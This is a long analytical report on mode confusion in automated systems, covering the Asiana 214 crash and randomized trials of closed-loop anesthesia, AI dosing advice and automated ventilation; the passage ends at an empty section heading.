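On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in good visibility. Three of the 307 people on board died. A trainee captain was flying, an instructor captain was monitoring, and a relief first officer was watching from a seat behind them. The airport's glideslope was out of service, so the trainee had to judge the descent by eye and by the runway lights that show whether an aircraft is high or low.

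In a case study of the accident, Albright reproduces the investigators' second-by-second account of the approach. The aircraft was too high, and the trainee wanted to descend faster. At 11:26:25.7, at about 1,500 feet, the autopilot changed to a mode called flight level change, which flies toward whatever altitude the pilots have selected. The selected altitude was 3,000 feet, in case the landing had to be aborted, so the autopilot began a climb and the autothrottle began to add thrust. The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. At 11:26:33, the autothrottle responded by changing to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed.

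The word HOLD appeared on the annunciator on both pilots' main displays, although nobody had selected that mode, and none of the three pilots later remembered seeing it. AIN's *Asiana 214* says the instructor likely missed it because he was waiting for the aircraft to slow down enough to extend the flaps further. He was also saying "flight director" to the trainee half a second before the change, and the trainee answered "check" a second after it. The table follows the approach from the change to HOLD.

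| Seconds after the change to HOLD | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,300 | 165 | Crew sets a target speed of 137 knots |
| 22 | 1,000 | 151 | Descent rate reaches about 1,500 feet per minute |
| 42 | 500 | 137 | Speed reaches the target with the engines still at idle |
| 58 | 219 | 122 | Runway lights show the aircraft far too low |
| 66 | 124 | 114 | Caution chime sounds |
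| 70 | 90 | 110 | Instructor calls "speed" and pushes the levers forward |
| 73 | below 90 | not given | Control column shakes to warn of a stall |

The Asiana plane's tail hit the seawall two to three seconds after the stall warning, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Asiana pilot says landing was ‘very stressful’ before crash*.

For the first 42 seconds, the pilots could not tell from the speed which mode the autothrottle was in. The aircraft had to slow to 137 knots anyway, and an autothrottle that was controlling speed would also have kept the engines at idle. The two modes differed only at 137 knots, when an autothrottle controlling speed would have added thrust. The trainee captain expected it to take over at that point, but it didn't, the reverse of what happened to Degani, whose cruise control unexpectedly took over when his car slowed to the stored speed.

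At that point, the crew had to notice that the levers had stayed still. Dekker (2009), in a report for the Dutch Safety Board on the crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 near Amsterdam, calls this problem "the noticing of a non-event". In that accident too, the autothrottle had left the engines at idle while the aircraft slowed.

How much time the crew had to react depends on which sign is counted as the first usable one. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* that the crew tried to abort the landing below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so. The aircraft passed 100 feet at about 11:27:41.6, which was 69 seconds after HOLD appeared, 27 seconds after the speed reached its target, and just over two seconds after the chime. There were other signs in between. At 500 feet the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute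 when about 700 was needed, and under Asiana's own rules the crew should have abandoned the landing there, whatever they believed about the autothrottle.

The trainee told investigators that he thought the autothrottle was "always working", even in HOLD, UPI (2013) reported. He also said that he was not very confident in his knowledge of the system and felt he should study more. Plane & Pilot's *Asiana Flight 214* adds that he expected the autothrottle to come out of idle by itself. The instructor saw the speed at about 120 knots near 200 feet and wondered whether the autothrottle had failed. The trainee's belief was about what HOLD does, which is the second of Degani's three sources of mode trouble. Neither pilot's belief was about which mode was active.

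The cockpit voice recording supports this reading. In *CVR Factual Report*, the NTSB's transcript, the instructor announces "hold flight level change speed" at 11:19:41, about seven minutes before the fatal change, and the trainee answers "check". They had exchanged the same "hold" and "check" at 11:02, so this crew did read the word on the annunciator. After the later exchange, the autothrottle returned to speed control automatically when the trainee selected vertical speed mode at 11:23:57. A pilot could easily conclude from such experience that the autothrottle will always leave HOLD by itself.

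The crew nearly reversed the change by chance. With the autopilot off, the autothrottle would have returned to speed mode if both pilots' flight directors (guidance bars on the main display) had been off at the same time. The trainee called for them to be off, but the two switches were never off together, according to the slides in NTSB's *Operational Factors*. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of turning both off and on again on another kind of approach, but Boeing's 777 manuals didn't mention this practice.

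The NTSB and Asiana disagreed about what was to blame. The NTSB named the crew's handling of the descent, the trainee's unintended deactivation of speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to abort. It listed as contributing factors the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately, along with fatigue and weak supervision by the instructor. Asiana blamed the design more directly. According to AIN (2014), it argued that the autothrottle's logic had disabled low-speed protection, that the aircraft didn't adequately warn the crew of this, and that the low-speed alert came too late for recovery. The two accounts are compatible on the facts. FlightGlobal quotes an NTSB member as noting that other 777 and 787 pilots had similarly misunderstood how the autothrottle and autopilot interact, which gives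 Asiana's account some support.

### Where in a flight confusion occurs

The trouble at San Francisco came on approach and involved both height and speed, which is where pilots say mode confusion is most common. Albano and colleagues surveyed 145 Brazilian airline pilots in 2021, 81% of whom flew the Boeing 737. Asked which phase of flight was most prone to mode confusion, 36% chose the approach, 23% the go-around (an aborted landing) and 22% the descent. None chose cruise or taxiing. Most of the pilots (89%) thought the modes controlling vertical path and speed were the most confusing. The modes they named most often were the versions of vertical navigation that had puzzled the 737 pilots in Sarter and Woods's survey three decades earlier.

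The pilots reported an average of two confusions a year. A third of them reported none in the past year, and about half reported one to three. Of the 145 pilots, 81 said that their latest confusion had not affected the flight. In 40 cases the crew had to correct the vertical path, and in 12 the approach became unstable or ended in a go-around. One pilot reported an accident but gave no details.

In the same survey, pilots discovered the confusion themselves in 81% of cases, and a colleague pointed it out in 17%. Alerts accounted for about 1% and air traffic control for none. These figures don't show how good pilots are at catching their own confusion, because respondents could not report confusion that nobody discovered. The respondents were also volunteers, recruited through a pilots' association and message groups, and the question about flight phases asked for their opinion rather than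 a count of events.

Between 2010 and 2014, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of US government and industry, sponsored a study of 18 accidents and incidents from roughly the preceding ten years. According to a summary by Daniels and colleagues, the analysts found 12 recurring problems in these events, in which crews had lost "airplane state awareness". The team then recommended safety measures in areas including awareness of attitude and energy and awareness of aircraft systems. Airplane state awareness is broader than mode awareness, because a crew can lose track of an aircraft's bank angle or speed without misunderstanding any mode. The 18 events should therefore not all be counted as mode confusion. NASA's experiment with the X marks was part of the follow-up to the study.

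### What the numbers can support

None of these sources gives the rate at which pilots make mode errors in ordinary flying. A rate needs two counts:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{mode errors}}{\text{opportunities for a mode error}}$$

Incident reports alone can't show how often pilots have trouble with automation. Vakil and colleagues, as described by Albano and colleagues, reviewed 300 voluntary reports from US pilots and classified 184 as involving trouble with the automation. About 63% of those 184 concerned vertical path and speed. These figures give some idea of what pilots find worth reporting, but nobody knows how many similar events went unnoticed or unreported, or how many mode changes passed without trouble. Sarter and Woods also object that such files cover only incidents severe enough to threaten safety.

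Simulator studies count both failures and opportunities for failure, but the researchers choose those opportunities because they expect trouble. Sixteen incomplete answers out of 20 is a valid failure rate for one rare situation, so multiplying it by the total number of takeoffs would not show how often pilots fail in normal operations.

The 18 events have a different limitation, because analysts selected them by their outcome. If crews on many safe flights are also briefly confused about a mode, researchers can learn little about how much confusion raises the risk from finding it in most accidents. The Brazilian answers suggest that harmless confusion is common. To estimate the risk, researchers would have to examine comparable uneventful flights as closely as accidents, but in a recent report funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Sarter still describes the data on pilots'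 monitoring as limited.

Another, more basic objection to the concept of mode awareness is that it leads to circular explanations. An investigator finds that a crew did not react to a mode change, concludes that they had lost mode awareness, and then cites that loss to explain why they did not react. The concept also shifts attention toward the pilots, because awareness is something a person has or loses, and because hindsight makes the one display that mattered look far more conspicuous than it was among all the others at the time.

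I think the objection is right about reports that stop at the label, but it does not dispose of the research.

 

Sarter and Woods asked pilots to predict the next annunciation before it appeared, which tested their awareness independently of how the flight turned out. The eye-tracking experiment distinguished failing to look at a change from looking at it without understanding it. Dividing mode awareness into such parts makes claims about it testable, and each part calls for a different remedy. The research also doesn't have to treat pilots as the cause of mode errors. *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks* (Sarter, 2008) reviews twenty years of this work and traces the errors to poor feedback, inadequate mental models, and the complexity and tight coupling of the systems.

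For flight 214, "the crew lost mode awareness" could mean that nobody saw the word HOLD or that the trainee did not know what HOLD does. The evidence for the first explanation is that three people did not remember seeing the word, but they could have seen it and forgotten. The second is better supported, because the trainee said he did not know what HOLD does, and the crew had read the word aloud twice in the preceding half hour without any sign of concern. A more conspicuous annunciation might therefore have caught his eye without prompting him to reach for the thrust levers.

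## Closed-loop anesthesia and its trials

The Asiana trainee could read the word HOLD without knowing what the autothrottle would do next. An anesthesiologist supervising an automatic infusion pump can also fail to predict what it will do. Predicting this requires knowing, first of all, how the controller turns a brain signal into a dose. Nearly all the controllers that researchers have tested against anesthesiologists in randomized trials follow fixed rules.

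### One control cycle

*Accuracy of closed-loop and open-loop propofol delivery systems by bispectral index monitoring* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a propofol pump with a built-in bispectral index (BIS) monitor. Suppose the target BIS is 50 and the surgeon's first incision pushes it up to 60. An electrode on the patient's forehead picks up the brain's electrical activity, which the monitor uses to update BIS every 5 seconds. The controller subtracts the target BIS from the reading, gets an error of +10 and raises the target concentration of propofol in the blood, so the pump speeds up. The extra propofol passes from the blood into the brain and, after a delay, starts to lower BIS. By then the monitor has produced many more readings and the cycle has repeated.

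This controller waits at least 15 seconds between changes to give each one time to act, but a change can take much longer than that to show up in BIS. If it took two minutes, the controller could make eight changes before the first one affected a reading.

The pump converts the chosen concentration into an infusion rate using average data on how the body distributes and clears propofol. Anesthesiologists call this target-controlled infusion and also use it without a closed loop, setting the concentration by hand. According to TopMedTalk, it is common outside the United States but lacks FDA approval, which may be one reason most of the recent trials below come from China, Japan and Europe.

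### How controllers choose the next dose

A PID controller adds up responses to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. If the target is 50 and BIS stays at 60 for a minute, the first response stays constant while the second keeps growing. When BIS returns to 50, the first disappears but the second remains. Some of that dose is necessary, because the patient needs steady propofol to stay asleep. The rest built up only because the drug was slow to act, and it pushes BIS below the target.

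Responding to the rate of change can compensate for delay by acting before the error gets large, but it also magnifies noise. A patient's movement can raise BIS within seconds even if the patient is no closer to waking. Xie and colleagues gave repeated doses of a muscle relaxant partly for this reason, since movement could trigger propofol that the patient didn't need. Averaging reduces the noise but slows the response. In *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, Hua, Du and colleagues (2024) tested a controller that averages BIS over three minutes. If BIS jumps from 50 to 65 and stays there, the average will have reached only 55 a minute later.

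Some systems control two drugs from one signal. *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery* (Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues, 2020) used a PID system that gives both propofol and remifentanil, a short-acting opioid painkiller. Its design is based on the assumption that BIS changes during surgery because painful stimulation changes, so it adjusts only remifentanil when the error is small and both drugs when the error is larger. An anesthesiologist who doesn't know this rule might wonder why propofol isn't changing when BIS rises.

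Model-based controllers deal with delay by using a model of the patient to predict how BIS would change under different dosing plans. The software picks the best plan, carries out its first step and then recalculates from the next reading. *Incremental Model Predictive Control for Reference Tracking of Nonlinear Anesthesia Dynamics* is a recent example. *Pharmacokinetic modelling during long-term anesthesia* describes simulations with a new reading every 5 seconds and a prediction period about three times as long as the patient model takes to settle after a change. The simulations left out surgical stimulation, so they don't show how the controller would respond to an incision.

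The predictions depend on the accuracy of the patient model. *The future of target-controlled infusion and new pharmacokinetic models* warns that all the drug models in use are imperfect, and that how a patient distributes and breaks down a drug can change considerably within a short time. A controller whose model predicts that BIS will fall in one minute will overdose a patient whose BIS takes two, unless it corrects the model as it runs.

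A reinforcement learning controller learns its dosing rule through training instead of following one written by a person. In 2022, MIT News described a controller whose neural networks learned which propofol doses keep a patient unconscious and how to judge the results of those doses. It outperformed more traditional software on simulated patients and came close to anesthesiologists' performance when researchers checked what it would have done in recorded cases. Such a controller can learn to allow for delay and interference, but only of the kinds present in its training, and no method can compensate for a brain signal that no longer reflects the state of the patient's brain.

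### How researchers score a controller

Xie and colleagues set out the usual measures. Performance error (PE) is the difference between a reading and the target, as a percentage of the target:

$$\text{PE}_j = 100 \times \frac{\text{BIS}_j - \text{target}}{\text{target}}$$

Suppose the target is 50 and the monitor gives five readings.

| BIS reading | Performance error | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
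| 45 | −10% | 10% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 55 | +10% | 10% |
| 60 | +20% | 20% |
| 40 | −20% | 20% |

The median absolute performance error (MDAPE) is the middle value of the last column, which is 10%. It measures the typical distance from the target in either direction. Wobble measures how much BIS varies around the patient's own typical level:

$$\text{wobble} = \text{median}\,\bigl|\text{PE}_j - \text{median}(\text{PE})\bigr|$$

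The median of the five signed errors is 0%, so the wobble is also 10%. The two measures differ when BIS is steady at the wrong level. A patient whose BIS stays at 60 has an MDAPE of 20% and a wobble of zero.

The global score combines both with the time in range, and lower is better:

$$\text{global score} = \frac{\text{MDAPE} + \text{wobble}}{\text{fraction of time with BIS from 40 to 60}}$$

All five readings are within the range, so the score is (10 + 10) / 1 = 20.

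Brief extremes barely affect a median. If the last reading were 20, which would mean very deep anesthesia, instead of 40, MDAPE and wobble would both still be 10%. The global score would rise only to 25, because one reading in five would be out of range. A short, dangerous overshoot after a confused takeover could therefore have almost no effect on a trial's main result.

The measures can also give different results. Xie and colleagues randomized patients having breast surgery to automatic or manual control and analyzed 156 of them. The automatic group had a better (lower) median global score, 34.3 against 42.2, but BIS was in range for almost the same share of the time, 68.7% against 66.7%. The automatic group also received 19% more propofol, perhaps partly because its typical BIS was lower, about 48 against about 51. Xie and colleagues suggest that their experienced anesthesiologists could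 anticipate events, while the controller could only react to them.

### What the trials found about holding BIS in range

Eichhorn summarizes Felippe and colleagues' meta-analysis of 17 trials. Its main outcome was the share of time that BIS stayed within 10 units of the target. Automatic control increased this by 17.6%, presumably percentage points, since the outcome is a percentage. In a two-hour operation, that would be about 21 more minutes. Patients under automatic control also spent less time with BIS below 40 and had their breathing tubes removed sooner, but they did not receive less propofol. Time with BIS above 60 did not differ between the groups.

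Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* reports a 17.2% reduction in deep anesthesia. If both figures are percentage points, nearly all of the gain came from avoiding excessive depth. That fits a tendency among anesthesiologists to err on the side of too much drug, since a patient waking during surgery is a more obvious failure than one sleeping too deeply.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Clinical Performance and Safety of Closed-Loop Systems* (2017), found a similar effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.7 to 23.1 percentage points across 15 trials of anesthetic drugs. Results differed widely between trials, probably partly because the standard of manual care varied. In an earlier multicenter trial, automatic control kept BIS in range 81.4% of the time, compared with 55.3% for anesthesiologists, a much larger gap than Xie and colleagues found.

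Hua and colleagues found a smaller advantage in 119 children aged 1 to 6 at three Chinese hospitals. BIS was in range 79.9% of the time under automatic control and 73.6% under manual control. The gain came from less time above 60, not less time below 40. The controller adjusted the propofol about 21 times an hour, compared with about 5 times for the anesthesiologists. Children under automatic control did not recover any faster.

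Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann (2024) were more cautious about the evidence in *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*. Their review covered 32 randomized studies of propofol, muscle relaxants, insulin and drugs that raise or lower blood pressure. Most of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias, and the certainty of the evidence was low or very low for most outcomes. Patients under automatic propofol control recovered 1.3 minutes sooner on average, a difference few patients or hospitals would notice.

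Felippe's newer result doesn't contradict this, because trials can show fairly consistently that machines hold BIS better while providing little evidence about whether patients benefit. The main outcome also favors the machine because the controller is designed to hold BIS, whereas an anesthesiologist may accept a BIS of 38 for a few minutes because the blood pressure is fine and the surgeon is about to make a painful cut.

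### Whether a steadier BIS helps patients

Joosten and colleagues looked for a benefit that patients might notice. They randomized 90 people aged 60 or over who were having noncardiac surgery in Brussels to either manual care or a combination of three independent controllers. One controller gave propofol and remifentanil, another gave fluids, and the third adjusted the ventilator. The main outcome was the change in score on a 30-point test of memory, attention and other mental abilities a week after surgery.

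The median score fell by 1 point in the manual group and did not change in the automatic group (P = 0.033), and the difference remained at three months. But when Joosten and colleagues adjusted for each patient's score before surgery, the estimated difference at one week was 0.7 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 1.6). A more detailed set of cognitive tests showed no difference between the groups.

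Patients who spent more time below a BIS of 40 tended to lose more points. The correlation was 0.22, so time below 40 accounts for about 5% of the variation in score changes. The trial cannot show which controller helped, if any did. Differences in staff and monitoring could also have affected the result. Three of the investigators managed every patient in the automatic group, while colleagues outside the study managed the others, and only the automatic group was certain to have an arterial catheter and a cardiac output monitor. Three of the authors had financial interests in companies that develop such systems. The result is a reason to run a larger trial but weak evidence that automation protects the brain.

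A much larger trial tested BIS guidance without automatic control. *Bispectral Index-guided Anesthesia for Older Patients Having Noncardiac Surgery* (2025) reports on 6,982 patients aged 65 or over at 21 Chinese hospitals. Anesthesiologists adjusted the drugs to keep BIS between 40 and 60 in one group and worked without seeing BIS in the other. After a year, 10.2% of the guided group and 10.0% of the other group had died. Complication rates within 30 days were 10.4% in the guided group and 10.6% in the other.

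Mean BIS was 47 with guidance and 46 without it, so the trial hardly changed the depth of anesthesia and cannot show whether changing it would help. It does show that anesthesiologists can reach a suitable average depth without the monitor, which leaves a machine less room for improvement than the meta-analyses suggest. However, a patient who spends half an operation at a BIS of 30 and half at 62 also averages 46, and closed-loop control is meant to prevent such swings.

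Some short-term benefits are more plausible. *Bispectral index-guided versus standard anaesthesia monitoring for intraoperative awareness prevention* reports a trial of 200 patients in which BIS guidance reduced the use of the inhaled anesthetic sevoflurane by 24% and patients woke faster. No patient in either group had definite recall of the operation. People adjusted the anesthetic in this trial too, so the reduction came from the BIS readings and did not require a closed loop.

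### Controlling pain and blood pressure

BIS is a poor guide to pain. In *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, Hureau, Caillau and colleagues (2025) instead used an index of the patient's stress response that a monitor calculates from variations in heart rate. Their rule-based controller gives more remifentanil when the index falls and less when it rises, and it stops the infusion if systolic blood pressure drops below 80 mmHg or heart rate below 45 beats per minute.

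Hureau and colleagues randomized 52 adults having burn surgery to automatic or manual control of the painkiller remifentanil. The automatic group received about 18% less of it. Among patients who had episodes of abnormal blood pressure or heart rate, the episodes took up a median of 4.2% of the time under anesthesia in the automatic group and 19.4% in the manual group. More patients had such episodes under automatic control (12 against 8), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Anesthesiologists controlled propofol by hand in both groups, and BIS was below 40 for about half of the time, so the remifentanil loop could work well while patients were too deeply asleep.

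Blood pressure control has a different delay because, unless the patient has a catheter in an artery, an arm cuff takes the measurement every few minutes. The rule-based system in *Development and evaluation of an automated phenylephrine delivery system* (Nagata, Morinushi and colleagues, 2025) used a reading every 2.5 minutes and gave phenylephrine, a drug that narrows blood vessels, when mean pressure fell below 65. Among 20 patients, blood pressure was acceptable for 84.5% of the time in the automatic group and 72.5% in the manual group.

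The comparison was somewhat unfair to the anesthesiologists. The protocol prohibited them from giving phenylephrine before the pressure had fallen too low, so they could not use their ability to anticipate a drop. The trial shows that the machine reacts well to low pressure, but not how it compares with an anesthesiologist who prevents the drop.

In *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension* (2025), Matsuki, Mizuta and colleagues randomized 79 fairly healthy patients to automatic or manual fluid control. Mean arterial pressure was at least 65 mmHg for 82.0% of the time in the automatic group and 79.9% in the manual group. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the system as no worse than manual control if the confidence interval for the difference excluded a deficit of 5 percentage points. The interval's lower limit was −4.7, so the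 system narrowly met this criterion. A machine gave phenylephrine in both groups, so the trial tested automatic fluid control and provides little evidence about automatic phenylephrine.

### An AI's advice compared with anesthesiologists' decisions

Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a learned system without letting it control anything. In *Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General Anesthesia Management*, they ran the software on the records of 1,008 patients from six Chinese hospitals and compared its recommendations with what the anesthesiologists had done. The system uses neural networks to adjust infusion rates and written rules to handle safety thresholds. At least one author is affiliated with the company that developed it.

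Chen and colleagues counted a match when the AI and the anesthesiologist both changed or gave the same drug within a five-minute window. The table's matches for blood-pressure and heart-rate drugs are calculated from their published counts.

| Drug | Effect | Anesthesiologists | AI | Matches | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | Keeps patient asleep | 5,996 | 5,463 | 5,463 | 91.1% |
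| Urapidil | Lowers blood pressure | 460 | 1,509 | 452 | 29.8% |
| Ephedrine | Raises blood pressure | 132 | 481 | 91 | 17.4% |
| Atropine | Speeds up the heart | 99 | 172 | 49 | 22.1% |
| Esmolol | Slows the heart | 7 | 5 | 5 | 71.4% |

Overall agreement was 73.3%, but it falls to 26.3% when propofol is excluded. The propofol figure is generous because it counts any change of dose as a match, regardless of direction. In 1,717 of the 5,463 matches (31%), one party raised the dose and the other lowered it. Requiring the same direction would reduce overall agreement to about 53% of the same events. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such conflicts could severely affect patient safety in real use.

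The AI's propofol recommendations came about 78 seconds before the anesthesiologists' changes, and its urapidil recommendations about 163 seconds before. There was no clear difference for atropine or ephedrine. The AI was timed to when it produced a recommendation, but the anesthesiologists were timed to when the record showed the drug being given, so the AI's times leave out how long someone would take to read the advice, decide whether to follow it and act. The urapidil figure is also odd, since a five-minute window centered on an event allows only 150 seconds on either side.

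Most of the disagreement over blood pressure came from urapidil. The AI recommended it 1,057 times when anesthesiologists did not give it, and anesthesiologists gave it 8 times when the AI did not recommend it. The system followed fixed criteria, such as recommending urapidil whenever systolic pressure exceeded 130 and diastolic pressure was at least 60. An anesthesiologist might not treat a systolic reading of 135 in a patient whose pressure is normally 150, or might wait because the surgeon is about to finish. The disagreement therefore probably comes more from the thresholds people set than from anything the neural networks learned.

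Chen and colleagues suggest that the AI may be more proactive and follow guidelines more closely, and they cite evidence that low blood pressure during surgery harms patients. That evidence could justify some of the extra ephedrine, but it is weak support for the extra urapidil, which lowers blood pressure and made up most of the AI's extra recommendations.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the AI could safely control the drugs, because every reading it received came from a patient whom an anesthesiologist was treating. Suppose the AI recommends too little propofol at minute 10. In the recording, the anesthesiologist gives enough anyway, BIS stays at 50, and the AI's reading at minute 11 comes from a well-anesthetized patient. If the AI had been in control, BIS would have risen, and its next decision would have started from a situation that the recording doesn't contain. Small errors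 can build up this way in a closed loop, but a comparison with old records can't show it because each reading reflects the anesthesiologist's doses. Chen and colleagues therefore say that their study cannot assess the clinical effect of the AI's advice, including on time in range.

Larger datasets don't remove this problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* describes a system that learned from 34,186 past operations to recommend fluids and blood-pressure drugs. In a test on 15,835 other operations, patients had fewer kidney injuries when the system scored their physicians' actions highly. But the scores depend on the patient's condition as well as the treatment, so healthier patients could receive high scores and avoid kidney injury whatever their physicians did.

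Randomized trials of advice from machine-learning models should give better evidence. In *AI Assisted Blood Pressure Control During Anesthesia*, researchers at two hospitals plan to test whether advice from a reinforcement-learning model increases the time that BIS stays between 40 and 60, and to compare drug use, low blood pressure and recovery times. Decentrialz lists a 150-patient study of a machine-learning "co-pilot" for opioid dosing. The Pontifical Catholic University of Chile leads the study, which was recruiting in March 2026.

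### Overrides, mode errors and failures

A few of these trials counted how often people intervened, and they did so often enough to make intervening a routine part of the job. In the automatic group of Joosten's trial, anesthesiologists overrode the upper limit on propofol in 9 patients and on remifentanil in 13 to keep BIS in range. In Hureau's trial, anesthesiologists switched off automatic control in 9 of 26 patients to give extra remifentanil, and did so twice in 4 of them. In Matsuki's trial, 5 of 39 patients went over to manual control after five consecutive doses of phenylephrine failed to raise their blood pressure enough.

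The counts don't show whether the person taking over understood what the controller had been doing. None of these trials included mode errors or mode awareness as an outcome. Hureau and colleagues write that a supervisor has to understand why such a system changes the dose, and they believe that any anesthetist could easily understand theirs. They may be right, since its rules are short, but Sarter and Woods found that some experienced pilots were unaware of gaps in their knowledge until someone questioned them.

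The people running the machines were also unusually well prepared and supported. Xie and colleagues required a month of training and at least 10 successful closed-loop cases before an anesthesiologist could take part. Hureau and colleagues had an engineer standing by in case the software malfunctioned. These precautions are sensible in a trial, but they mean the results don't show how well a tired anesthesiologist would do with a machine they use twice a month.

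Automation may also change how closely anesthesiologists watch. Hua and colleagues cite a study by Dussaussoy and colleagues in which anesthesiologists looked at the monitors and the infusion system less often under closed-loop control, while anesthetic depth was controlled about as well. The usual interpretation is that automation frees attention for the rest of the patient's care, but it could equally mean that the anesthesiologist knows less about the recent doses when the controller stops. Which effect matters more depends on how often the controller stops and how much time there is to respond before the patient is harmed.

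Serious failures are too rare to measure in trials of this size. Roughly half of the 1,898 patients in Felippe's meta-analysis, or about 950, would have had automatic control. Even if none of them came to harm after a takeover, the true rate of such harm could be as high as about 1 in 300, by the usual rule of dividing 3 by the number of patients.

The trial reports give little detail about the failures that did occur. In one of Matsuki's patients, staff had misplaced the electrode that measures muscle relaxation. The patient moved during surgery, and control of the muscle relaxant went from automatic to manual. Matsuki reports that the patient was safe but not how long it took to find the cause. Researchers could record such details with little extra work. Joosten's system already stored data from the BIS monitor and both pumps every 5 seconds. If it also recorded who was in control, researchers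 could see what happened to the patient in the minutes after every takeover.

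## Closed-loop ventilation and its trials

An anesthesia controller typically adjusts one or two drugs for a few hours. An automated ventilator in intensive care may adjust four settings at once for several days, while the nurses and doctors supervising it change with every shift. The modes that researchers have tested in randomized trials use fixed algorithms, not learned models.

A few quantities are enough to follow what these machines do. Tidal volume is the amount of air in one breath, roughly half a liter in an adult, and minute volume is tidal volume times breathing rate. Part of each breath fills only the airways leading to the lungs, called the dead space, where no gas exchange takes place. The rest removes carbon dioxide, which a sensor measures at the end of each exhalation. Oxygenation depends mostly on two other settings: the oxygen fraction of the inhaled gas and positive end-expiratory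 pressure (PEEP), the pressure the ventilator maintains after exhalation to keep the lungs from collapsing. A light sensor on the skin measures the resulting oxygen saturation.

Ventilators can injure patients' lungs. *Advanced modes of mechanical ventilation and optimal targeting schemes* (van der Staay and Chatburn, 2018) describes a large trial in 2000 which found that patients with acute lung injury were less likely to die with tidal volumes of about 6 mL per kilogram of ideal body weight, calculated from height and sex, than with about 12. Small tidal volumes are now standard care, but maintaining them takes frequent adjustment, which closed-loop ventilation automates.

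### The loops inside INTELLiVENT-ASV

Most of the recent evidence concerns INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on Hamilton Medical ventilators. ASV stands for adaptive support ventilation, an older mode that is now the innermost of several control loops. Given a target minute volume, ASV selects a breathing rate and a tidal volume and adjusts the pressure of each breath to deliver them.

A second loop sets that target. A patient who develops a fever, for example, produces more carbon dioxide. When the exhaled carbon dioxide rises above the clinician's chosen range, this loop raises the target minute volume, and ASV calculates a new rate and tidal volume. Two more controllers adjust the oxygen fraction and PEEP to keep oxygen saturation within its own range.

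Another part of the software reduces support as the patient recovers. According to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a critical appraisal of the largest trial, the software gradually lowers the target minute volume and lets carbon dioxide rise 5 mmHg higher than during full support, while checking whether the patient has started to breathe. It can also run a breathing trial, in which the patient gets minimal help for about 30 minutes. If the patient fails, the ventilator ends the breathing trial, returns to the previous level of support and records the changes in a log. A nurse who was away at the time might find the ventilator at the same level of support as before and be able to learn what had happened only from the log.

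### The breathing rate that takes the least work

The same amount of fresh air can reach the lungs in slow, deep breaths or in fast, shallow ones. Deep breaths take more work because they stretch the lungs further. Shallow breaths waste more air, because each one has to fill the dead space again. In 1950, the physiologist Otis and colleagues proposed that the brain settles on the rate in between that takes the least muscular work. Mead later simplified the mathematics to the formula on which ASV is based:

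$$f = \frac{-1 + \sqrt{1 + 4\pi^2\,RC\,\dfrac{MV_A}{V_D}}}{2\pi^2\,RC}$$

Here *f* is the breathing rate, *MV*<sub>A</sub> is the minute volume that gets past the dead space, and *V*<sub>D</sub> is the dead space. *R* is airway resistance, and *C* is compliance, a measure of how easily the lungs stretch. Their product, *RC*, is a time that describes how quickly the lungs fill and empty.

Van der Staay and Chatburn give typical values for a 70 kg adult with normal lungs: a resistance of 10 cmH₂O per liter per second, a compliance of 0.055 liters per cmH₂O and a dead space of 0.154 liters. *RC* is therefore 0.55 seconds. If the patient needs 5 liters a minute past the dead space, or 0.083 liters a second, the formula gives

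$$f = \frac{-1 + \sqrt{1 + 39.5 \times 0.55 \times 0.541}}{19.7 \times 0.55} \approx 0.237 \text{ breaths per second}$$

or about 14 breaths a minute. Each breath then has to carry 5,000 / 14.2 = 352 mL of useful air plus 154 mL for the dead space, 506 mL in all. The optimum is fairly flat. In the same model, 10 breaths a minute would take only about 4% more work, and 30 would take about 22% more.

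The next table repeats the calculation with their values for two kinds of diseased lungs. Severe acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) makes the lungs stiff, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) narrows the airways, so the lungs empty slowly.

| Lungs | *RC* (seconds) | Breaths per minute | Tidal volume (mL) | mL per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe ARDS | 0.35 | 16.6 | 455 | 6.5 |
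| Normal | 0.55 | 14.2 | 506 | 7.2 |
| COPD | 1.20 | 10.5 | 628 | 9.0 |

The formula sensibly gives stiff lungs smaller breaths and obstructed lungs more time to exhale. But Otis was describing how people breathe without a ventilator, not how to protect injured lungs, and the formula's tidal volume for COPD is above the usual limit of 8 mL per kilogram. *Adaptive mechanical ventilation with automated minimization of mechanical power* notes that ASV may deliver larger breaths than lung-protective guidance recommends, especially when the lungs stretch easily. Commercial versions add rules that cap the tidal volume in some situations.

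The optimal breathing rate depends on the goal. Mead also derived the rate that minimizes the average force from the breathing muscles, which for the normal lungs above is about 21 breaths a minute with a tidal volume of about 390 mL. Van der Staay and Chatburn conclude that choosing what to optimize matters much more than how to optimize it, and that this choice still rests on fairly arbitrary assumptions.

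The formula also needs an estimate of dead space. ASV uses 2.2 mL per kilogram for everyone, which is 154 mL in this patient, but in severe ARDS the effective figure may be twice that. At the settings in the table, only about 2.4 of the intended 5 liters a minute would then take part in gas exchange. With plain ASV, a clinician has to notice the rising carbon dioxide and raise the target. INTELLiVENT-ASV raises it automatically, though the patient's carbon dioxide may be too high for some time first.

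### What the clinician still sets

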